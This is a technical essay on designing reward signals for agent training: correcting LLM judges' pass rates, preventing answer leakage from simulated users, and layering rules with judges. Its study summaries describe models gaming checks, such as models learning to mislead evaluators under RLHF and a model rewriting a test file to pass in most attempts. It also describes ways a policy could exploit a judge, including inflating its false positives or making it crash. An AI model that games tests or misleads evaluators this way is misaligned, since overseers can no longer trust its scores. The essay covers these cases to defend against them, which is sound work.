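*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, re-examines the original paper's code. In the story task, the model picks one of two answers and argues for it. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The model in training saw only an extract from the story, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these extracts lacked enough information to settle the question. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

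Fluri and colleagues then reran one setting with a newer model, the full story and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original experiment. The original result therefore depended heavily on the set-up, but the rerun doesn't show exactly why. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

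Fluri and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately not shown the whole story, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen it either. Fluri and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information. Neither side disputes that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is when evaluators can check the work.

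### Knowing too little and revealing too much

In the outage example, a shop owner who scores the agent's report without seeing the incident record can judge only whether it sounds convincing, so access to the record would help. More information would not fix the simulated engineer, who already has the record and reveals too much of it. Checking the submissions against the answer key would expose the owner's wrong verdicts but not the engineer's leak, because a leaked answer is correct.

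Replacing the language model with a person doesn't remove the risk of leaking answers. A person playing the engineer who knows about the certificate might ask, "Have you looked at anything that expires?" A human grader who comments between attempts could give the same hint.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A small set of human labels can show how far a judge's pass rate is from the true success rate. Solving the earlier expected-reward formula for the success rate gives

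true rate = (observed rate − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to LLM judges. The correction needs separate false-positive and false-negative rates, so a single agreement figure isn't enough. *RubricBench* (2026), for example, had experts check 200 automated decisions about whether rubric items matched, and reports an agreement of 0.79, which doesn't show which kind of error was more common.

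Suppose a judge passes 30% of an agent's episodes, and people label 200 of them chosen at random. They find 160 failures, of which the judge passed 24 (15%), and 40 successes, of which it rejected two (5%). The corrected rate is

(0.30 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.15) = 0.19

The agent therefore succeeds in about 19% of episodes, not 30%. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it.

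The estimate is still uncertain. Even if the judge has scored a very large number of episodes, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. In one case they mention, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten percentage points wide, but the estimated success rate there is zero, so the interval can't extend below the estimate.

The same 200 labels also provide a direct estimate, since people passed 40 of them, or 20%. A third method, PPI++, starts from that figure and adjusts it using the judge:

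estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all episodes − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and is about 0.6 here. The judge passed 62 of the 200 sampled episodes (31%), so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.31), or about 19%.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30% | Misses the judge's bias |
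| People's labels alone | 20% | About ±5.5 points |
| Correction from error rates | 19% | About ±6 points |
| PPI++ | 19% | About ±4 points |

With a fresh random sample, the error-rate correction is no more precise here than the human labels alone. But a builder can apply the same error rates to later episodes without new labels, as long as the rates haven't changed.

All three methods treat the human labels as correct. They also measure progress without improving the reward. Applying the correction to every episode's score during training would subtract one constant and divide by another, leaving the group-relative advantages unchanged.

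### Why the sample must be renewed

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Training can break this condition because it changes what the wrong answers look like. In Zhou's experiment, for example, an unchanged judge accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after training than before.

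Suppose the agent in the example learns a style that raises the judge's false-positive rate from 15% to 40%, while its true success rate stays at 19%. The judge now passes about 50% of episodes. A builder who still uses the old error rates would estimate the success rate at 44% and conclude that it had more than doubled.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden's index (1 minus the false-negative and false-positive rates) of 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. On maths questions the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.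 The correction divides by the index, so any mismatch in error rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

Two stages of one agent may differ less than two separate models, but the builder can't know whether they do without new labels. In the illustrative training run, ten samples of 200 episodes would take about 167 hours to label at five minutes per episode, less than 1% of the time needed to score every episode. The samples should be random if the aim is to estimate a rate. Deliberately difficult cases, like those in BAITBENCH, are better for learning how a judge fails.

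### Human demonstrations alongside a rule

People can also show what good work looks like. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a rule with demonstrations by training two models together. The first produces outputs, and the second, called a discriminator, learns to tell them from the demonstrations. The reward is

reward = (1 if the output passes the rule, otherwise 0) × D

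where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. A correct program that looks human-written might earn 0.8, a correct but strange one 0.1, and an incorrect one nothing. Because the discriminator keeps training, it can learn to recognise new habits as the first model develops them.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs, using 22,000 examples with human-written fixes. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the rule alone. The model trained on the rule alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while the one trained on the combined reward made edits about as small as human ones.

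The method also improved stories, with an LLM judge in place of the rule. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the first judge's reward alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

A third experiment used arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by changing the test file. Models trained with the rule alone cheated in more than 96% of attempts, even when penalised for moving away from their starting behaviour. With the discriminator, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. The result shows that mostly honest examples can discourage a known hack, but not that human demonstrations would work equally well.

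The discriminator can also learn to rely on superficial features. When it was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, which made training unstable, so Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. Their method also needs many demonstrations. Each of the three experiments used 15,000 to 25,000 training examples, and the human examples came from existing collections.

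For the outage example, the demonstrations could be records of engineers diagnosing past incidents. A discriminator might then give a low score to an agent that opens by asking what to write under "root cause". Damani and colleagues didn't test conversations like this. The records would also need to come from engineers who didn't know the cause when they started. An engineer who already knew it might go straight to the certificate, and the discriminator would then reward the agent for doing the same.

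## How to keep the answer from the agent and combine the three kinds of evaluator

The strongest protection against leakage is to withhold the answer. An engineer who doesn't know what stopped the payment service can't reveal the cause, and neither can a language model that has never received it. Weaker protections let a model or program use the answer but limit what it can pass on to the agent.

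### Protections, from strongest to weakest

| Protection | In the outage example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer from every model that talks to the agent | The engineer's prompt lists observations but not the cause | The cause, if the model works it out from the observations |
| Choose among fixed replies | A matcher picks one of several stored observations | A stored reply that reveals too much, or too many replies at once |
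| Return only "try again" | The agent learns that its last answer was wrong | The cause, by elimination |
| Mask the answer in feedback | A filter deletes "expired certificate" from comments | Paraphrases and hints |
| Instruct the model to keep the secret | The engineer's prompt forbids naming the cause | Anything, including the cause |

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether an agent can infer a user's preferences from past orders and conversations, then use them when it orders food or books travel. The benchmark withholds these preferences from GPT-4.1, which plays the user and is given only the request in its prompt. If the agent asks what the user likes, GPT-4.1 answers vaguely, for example with "whatever" or "you decide". It accepts or rejects a recommendation based only on conditions stated in the request, such as price or quantity, and gives no reason for a rejection.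 The evaluator has criteria based on the preferences, but it doesn't talk to the agent.

This protection makes the customer less realistic, because a person who dislikes spicy food would normally say so when asked. The restriction suits a test of whether the agent can use its records of the user, but it would be a poor way to train an agent to ask good questions.

The wording of a task can also reveal its answer. Flynt uses a language model to word GroundEval's questions but never gives it the correct answers. The model receives only details such as an employee's name, a date and a type of event. Code then rejects any question that contains the answer, a document's identifier or a phrase that hints at the answer. If the model's questions keep failing, a fixed template supplies the wording. The question generator also limits the number of questions about the same employee or type of event.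 It balances positive and negative cases so that an agent can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

Deleting the answer from a prompt may not remove it completely. Ghoroghchian and colleagues point out that parts of a hidden database query could still reach the model that writes the replies, through annotations, the database's structure or messages from the matcher. In the outage example, the engineer's prompt might omit the cause but include the certificate's expiry date, from which a capable model could work out the cause.

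Fixed replies prevent the engineer from adding such a conclusion. On four of their six datasets, Ghoroghchian and colleagues use code to choose the reply. The code searches each question for known terms and their synonyms, and refuses to answer if several terms match equally well. To allow freer wording, a builder can use a language model as the matcher and keep the replies fixed. The model may misinterpret the agent's question, but it can't add a new hint.

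For one dataset, a language model wrote the replies with access to the reference query, and the researchers audited the text before finalizing it. A hint about the answer could have survived the audit. But the dataset has only 1,755 open points, so people can review all the replies once, while they couldn't read every message a model generates during training.

*VitaBench 2.0* gives a good example of a reply that supplies a fact without the answer. A user who drinks strong coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks the agent to order a coffee before a meeting. The agent should ask when the meeting is. The prepared reply is that it's in the afternoon, and the agent has to combine this with what it knows about the user.

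The "try again" message that Liu, Wang and colleagues used contains less information than most fixed replies, but it ranks lower here because it depends directly on the target answer and so lets the agent rule out wrong answers, as described earlier. Limiting the number of attempts helps. With five equally likely causes, an agent allowed two guesses finds the right one only 40% of the time.

Masking is weaker still because the model can see the answer while it writes its comments. In *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model with the correct answer pointed out the earliest serious error in another model's solution and suggested a fix. Its instructions prohibited revealing the final answer, and a further step removed any accidental disclosure. But a suggested fix can determine the rest of a calculation even if the final number never appears.

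For logic puzzles, Choi and colleagues deliberately gave away part of the answer. They used a solving program to provide the correct values of up to four wrong cells per turn, for example that the person in House 1 is Eric, not Alice. At that rate, seven turns would be enough to reveal the whole solution to a puzzle with 25 cells. This is reasonable in a paper about how models use corrections, but as training feedback it would reward copying. The researchers also tried a weaker message, that the person is not Alice, which leaves the model to find the right name.

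An instruction to keep the answer secret is the weakest protection. Zhao and colleagues tested tutors that had such an instruction, and some still gave the answer to a trained student in more than 80% of conversations.

### Testing an environment for leaks

A builder can begin by having an agent name the cause of each incident from the alert alone. With five equally common causes to choose from, it should be right about 20% of the time. If it scores much higher, the alert may point to the cause, some causes may be more common than others, or the model may have seen the incidents before.

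Across the six datasets of Ghoroghchian and colleagues, the success rate without questions ranged from 7.9% to 48.2%. A high rate may mean that many requests were already clear enough, but the researchers also warn that some table names contain years that hint at the right table, and that their models may have seen the public source data during training. This test provides a baseline for the tests that follow, but it can't detect a leak in the oracle's replies because the oracle gives none.

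Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea when they build tasks. They add wrong options that fit the user's literal request but violate a hidden preference, such as a popular sweetened coffee for someone who takes no sugar. An agent without access to the user's history should often choose one of these. If it succeeds anyway, the task doesn't test whether an agent uses that history.

If the agent receives comments between attempts, the builder should also measure how much it improves by retrying without them. Cupiał and colleagues found that retries alone produced more than half the improvement on olympiad maths. The builder can then measure how much the answer adds by comparing a commentator that has it with one that doesn't. Some of that extra improvement may come from better teaching rather than from leaking the answer, so someone still has to read the comments.

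A third test uses questions with no specific content. Ghoroghchian and colleagues had a script alternate between "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." until it ran out of turns. Under their definition, a perfect oracle gives no credit for either question. On the Bird tasks, the matcher based on Qwen3-14B credited the script with 7.8% of the open points, and the one based on Gemma-3-27B credited it with 74.1%. On AmbiQT, the Gemma matcher credited it with all the open points.

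This test needs no trained agent, so a builder can use it to choose a matcher before training starts. The result is only a lower limit on how much the matcher can leak, because other questions might extract more. It also depends on the designer's definition of a fair reply, since a real user might well volunteer details when asked to elaborate.

The two main leakage tests in the study need an actual agent. In the first, called the responder-leakage diagnostic, the builder runs the agent with the normal oracle, then repeats the tasks with the same matcher but with fixed, correct replies in place of the model's. Any fall in the success rate measures how much the model's replies gave away.

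The result approximates the total leakage only if the matcher is almost perfect. If replacing the matcher with a perfect one would change the conversation in at most 4% of episodes, the result is within 4 percentage points of the total. With a lenient matcher such as Gemma's, the result is a poor estimate of the total, because a reply that contains only what the matcher has authorised can still reveal too much.

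The specification-randomization diagnostic, the swapped-task test described earlier, can be used to test the matcher. In the outage example, the agent might read an alert about a slow search page and question an engineer who knows only about payments. The test measures the share of open points that the matcher credits to these questions.

This share equals the leakage for the misinformed agent only if a perfect matcher would give the agent no credit, but some questions happen to fit both tasks. On AmbiQT, even the fixed code credited the agent with 13.1% of the points. If we treat that code as perfect and subtract 13.1 from each model's share, the leakage is 57.8 percentage points for Gemma and −3.2 for Qwen. These figures apply to the agent's normal behaviour only if nearly all its questions are general enough to suit any task.

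Mistakes in the fixed code that stands in for a perfect oracle affect both diagnostics, and technical failures can also distort the comparison. On 162 training tasks in one dataset, the text was too long for the language-model oracles, so every episode counted as a failure. With the fixed code, the agent solved 95 to 112 of those tasks. A builder who missed this could conclude that the language models were withholding too much. Comparisons should include only tasks that every version of the oracle can complete.

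The researchers avoided a language-model judge in these tests because it would be another component they couldn't fully trust. The tests require a lot of computation, however. Measuring leakage for the untrained agent took 234 runs and 141,024 episodes.

Searching messages for the target answer takes much less compute. The search should cover synonyms and identifiers but ignore any term the agent used first, since an engineer who repeats "certificate" from the agent's question hasn't revealed it. Like the word filter described earlier, this search misses hints.

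A judge can look for hints, but it needs its own validation. Suppose 2% of replies contain a leak, and the judge flags 80% of those and 5% of the harmless replies. It will flag 6.5% of all replies, about three times the true leak rate, and only about a quarter of the flagged replies will contain leaks. People therefore have to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies to correct the estimate, as they would for any other judge's pass rate.

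A simulated customer could reveal every preference without producing a suspiciously high success rate, so a high rate is not a reliable warning sign either. In *VitaBench 2.0*, models that received the user's true preferences still averaged only 52.7% for the DeepSeek models and 51.2% for the Claude models.

### A rule first, then a judge

After removing answer leaks from the environment, the builder still has to decide how to combine the evaluators. OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, a well-documented example, uses rules and a judge in layers. The model's task is to draw an animal riding a vehicle, by default a pelican on a bicycle. It writes the picture as SVG, a text format that specifies shapes and coordinates, and never sees the rendered image.

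The first layer is a pass-or-fail check in code. It rejects broken files, blank pictures and two kinds of cheating. One is embedding a ready-made photograph, which looks perfect to a judge and can be detected only in the file's source. The other is writing the words "a pelican riding a bicycle" on the canvas. Rejected pictures score zero and never reach the judge, which saves money.

The second layer consists of seven tests of the geometry, such as whether there are two wheels of similar size at the same height, with something joining them and a rider above. The third layer is a judge that can interpret images. It first describes the picture without being told the task, then answers yes-or-no questions about features such as a long beak. The blind description matters because leading questions easily sway the judge. It answered yes when asked whether one picture showed a pelican riding a bicycle,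 but described the same picture as a cartoon duck.

For pictures that pass the gate,

reward = 0.35 × geometry score + 0.65 × judge's score

Strong models find the task easy. Of 139 pictures from seven leading models, 136 had perfect geometry and 47 had a perfect total. OpenEnv also trained a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for 80 steps, using a group-relative method. Two runs used only the gate and the geometry score, and one also used the judge. Each test scored 24 new pictures with all three layers:

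| | Before training (average of five tests) | Trained without the judge (two runs) | Trained with the judge (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
| Judge's score | 0.005 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Pictures that failed the gate, out of 24 | 3–13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

Without the judge, the model learned to write valid files and arrange shapes like a bicycle, but not to draw a bird. The geometry rule measures only part of the task, so two equal circles, a bar and a blob are enough for a perfect score.

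Adding the judge didn't help because the untrained model almost never drew anything the judge recognised. The judge gave any credit to only 2 of 24 pictures. If it gives every picture in a group zero, it contributes nothing to the advantages. OpenEnv recommends measuring how often the judge gives any credit before training with it.

OpenEnv is less convincing on why the run with the judge did worse. It argues that reducing the weight on geometry from 1.0 to 0.35 weakened the only useful signal. But if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, as the usual formula does, multiplying every reward by 0.35 leaves the advantages unchanged. There was only one such run, so the difference could be due to chance.

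The choice of judge also affects the score. Two judge models gave the same drawing 0.639 and 0.875, a difference that changes the final reward by 0.15. The default judge gave the same score eight times in a row.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

When a reward adds a rule's score to a judge's, a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. Multiplying the sum by the rule's verdict prevents this. Suppose the outage agent submits a cause, which a rule marks 1 or 0, and an explanation, which a judge scores from 0 to 1. The table uses OpenEnv's weights and shows group-relative advantages in brackets. The last column shows the sum multiplied by the rule's verdict.

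| Cause | Explanation | Judge's score | Added | Multiplied by the rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Convincing | 0.9 | 0.935 (+1.40) | 0.935 (+1.50) |
| Right | Poor | 0.2 | 0.480 (−0.18) | 0.480 (+0.32) |
| Wrong | Convincing | 0.9 | 0.585 (+0.18) | 0 (−0.91) |
| Wrong | Poor | 0.2 | 0.130 (−1.40) | 0 (−0.91) |

Adding the evaluators' scores gives a convincing explanation of the wrong cause a higher reward than a poor explanation of the right one. Giving the judge less weight would reverse that order, but when every attempt in a group names the wrong cause, training would still favour the most convincing one. Multiplying the scores gives all those attempts zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

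When a rule is wrong, multiplying the scores can lower the reward more than adding them. An early version of OpenEnv's geometry code overlooked wheels that a model had defined once and placed twice. It gave one picture of a capybara on a unicycle a geometry score of 0.333 instead of 1.000. The environment adds the scores, so the mistake lowered the picture's reward by 0.23. If it had multiplied the judge's score by the geometry score, the picture would have lost two-thirds of its reward. The developers found the bug, which the average scores had not revealed, by looking at low-scoring pictures.

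A builder should therefore multiply the score by the results of rules that almost never reject good work, such as a ban on embedded photographs or a check that the agent left unrelated records alone. Rules that measure quality imperfectly are safer when their results are added to other scores. Flynt multiplies GroundEval's combined score by a penalty for using forbidden documents, because no amount of accuracy should make up for using them.

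The reward code also has to handle a judge that crashes. For example, a picture with perfect geometry and a score of 0.2 from the judge gets a total of 0.48. If the judge crashed and the code gave geometry the full weight, the same picture would score 1.0, so the model could raise its reward by making the judge crash. OpenEnv leaves the judge's part at zero and flags the episode so that the trainer can retry or discard it.

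### Separate data for building and testing a judge

Developers improve a judge by looking at its mistakes and changing its prompt, so the examples they used can't show how often it will be wrong on new ones. OpenEnv's developers set the thresholds for their rules with a small collection of hand-made pictures. When they tested the rules on real model output, they found two faults that hadn't shown up with the pictures. One check rejected legitimate drawings made of filled shapes, and another scored unicycles as if they were bicycles.

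For the outage agent, a builder with 300 past incidents might use 100 to develop the judge, 100 to measure its error rates and 100 to evaluate the trained agent, and would need more incidents for training. The builder should keep all transcripts of an incident in the same set, because eight attempts at one outage share the same cause and much of the same evidence. If the builder changes the judge after seeing its errors on the second set, that set has become development data, and the builder needs new incidents to measure the new version's error rates.

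The final evaluation should also use a different judge from the one used in training or, better, a deterministic rule or human evaluators. An agent trained on one judge's verdicts may have learned that judge's preferences, so a high score from the same judge is weak evidence of improvement.

### Choosing evaluators for three tasks

| | Rules | LLM judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can score | Outcomes and actions that a builder can specify in advance | Free text and conduct, if the prompt contains enough evidence | Almost anything, with enough time and information |
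| Typical errors | Rejecting right answers in an unexpected form; missing whatever the rule leaves out | Accepting plausible or well-presented wrong answers | Disagreeing with each other; approving work they can't check |
| How the answer can leak | Readable answer keys or test files; stored replies that reveal too much | Comments and replies written with the answer in the prompt | Hints in conversation or comments |
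| Cost | Mostly in writing and testing tasks; very little per attempt | From under 2 cents per attempt to 27 cents per long report in the studies above | About $1 for a short text; over an hour for some expert comparisons |
| Repeatability | Same score for the same record | Often stable for one model, but different between models | Varies; two experts chose the same report 71% of the time |

For a database change, such as a refund, rules should determine most of the score. Code compares the final records with the required ones and gives a score of zero if the agent made any forbidden change. If the right outcome is to change nothing, the rule should also require evidence that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it refused. A language-model judge can check the agent's statements to the customer, but its score should count only if the records are right. The required final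 state should be stored on a system that the agent can't read, and the simulated customer doesn't need it. People are most useful before training, when they can check that each task has only one right outcome.

An outage diagnosis needs more protection, because the agent has to question a model that knows relevant facts. The builder can give the simulated engineer a list of observations that leaves out the cause. A language model then matches each question to an observation, and code returns the stored text. The agent submits one cause from a fixed list, and a rule marks it. A second rule can require that the agent has obtained at least one observation that distinguishes the right cause from the others. During training, the builder should regularly test saved copies of the agent with vague questions and swapped alerts, and have people read a random sample of its successful conversations,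 since reading only the failures would miss the leaks.

Grading a written explanation of the outage for the shop's owner depends most on judgement. Rules can check that the explanation names the right cause and that its times and amounts match the incident record. If those checks are reliable, the reward can be their result multiplied by a judge's score for clarity. The judge should see the incident record, including the cause, so that it can catch false claims the rules don't cover. This is safe as long as the judge returns only a number, and only after the agent has submitted its explanation. People should compare a fresh sample of explanations at each stage of training, because the agent's style will change and the judge may start giving higher scores to explanations that shop owners find no clearer.
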